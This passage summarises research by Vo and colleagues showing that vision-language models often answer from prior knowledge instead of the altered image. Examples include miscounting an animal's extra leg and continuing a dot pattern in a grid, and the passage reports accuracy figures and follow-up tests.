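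Earlier tests of such errors often put the misleading claim into the question. Vo and colleagues cite a question that asks whether a mouse is smaller than a cat when, in the picture, the mouse is larger. Either a yes-bias or the knowledge that mice are usually smaller would lead a model to wrongly answer "yes". Vo and colleagues make the same criticism of HallusionBench, so its high yes-rates may not measure yes-bias alone.

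Some of the mistakes could simply be counting errors, which are common in these models. But removing the background while keeping the objects to be counted raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.12%, which suggests that knowledge of the usual count also plays a part. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on the altered logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

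A simple classifier given the output of image encoders answered the leg-counting task correctly 95.26% of the time, so the encoders tested preserved information about the extra leg at the first stage of processing. This check requires access to a model's internal values, so it cannot show what happens inside the five commercial models.

A misleading pattern can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. The models had never seen these grids, but their accuracy on the exceptional cell was only 22.44%, and 56.02% of their wrong answers continued the pattern.

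As models without tools generated more reasoning, their accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% and then declined. Telling models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped only slightly. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, made similar mistakes.
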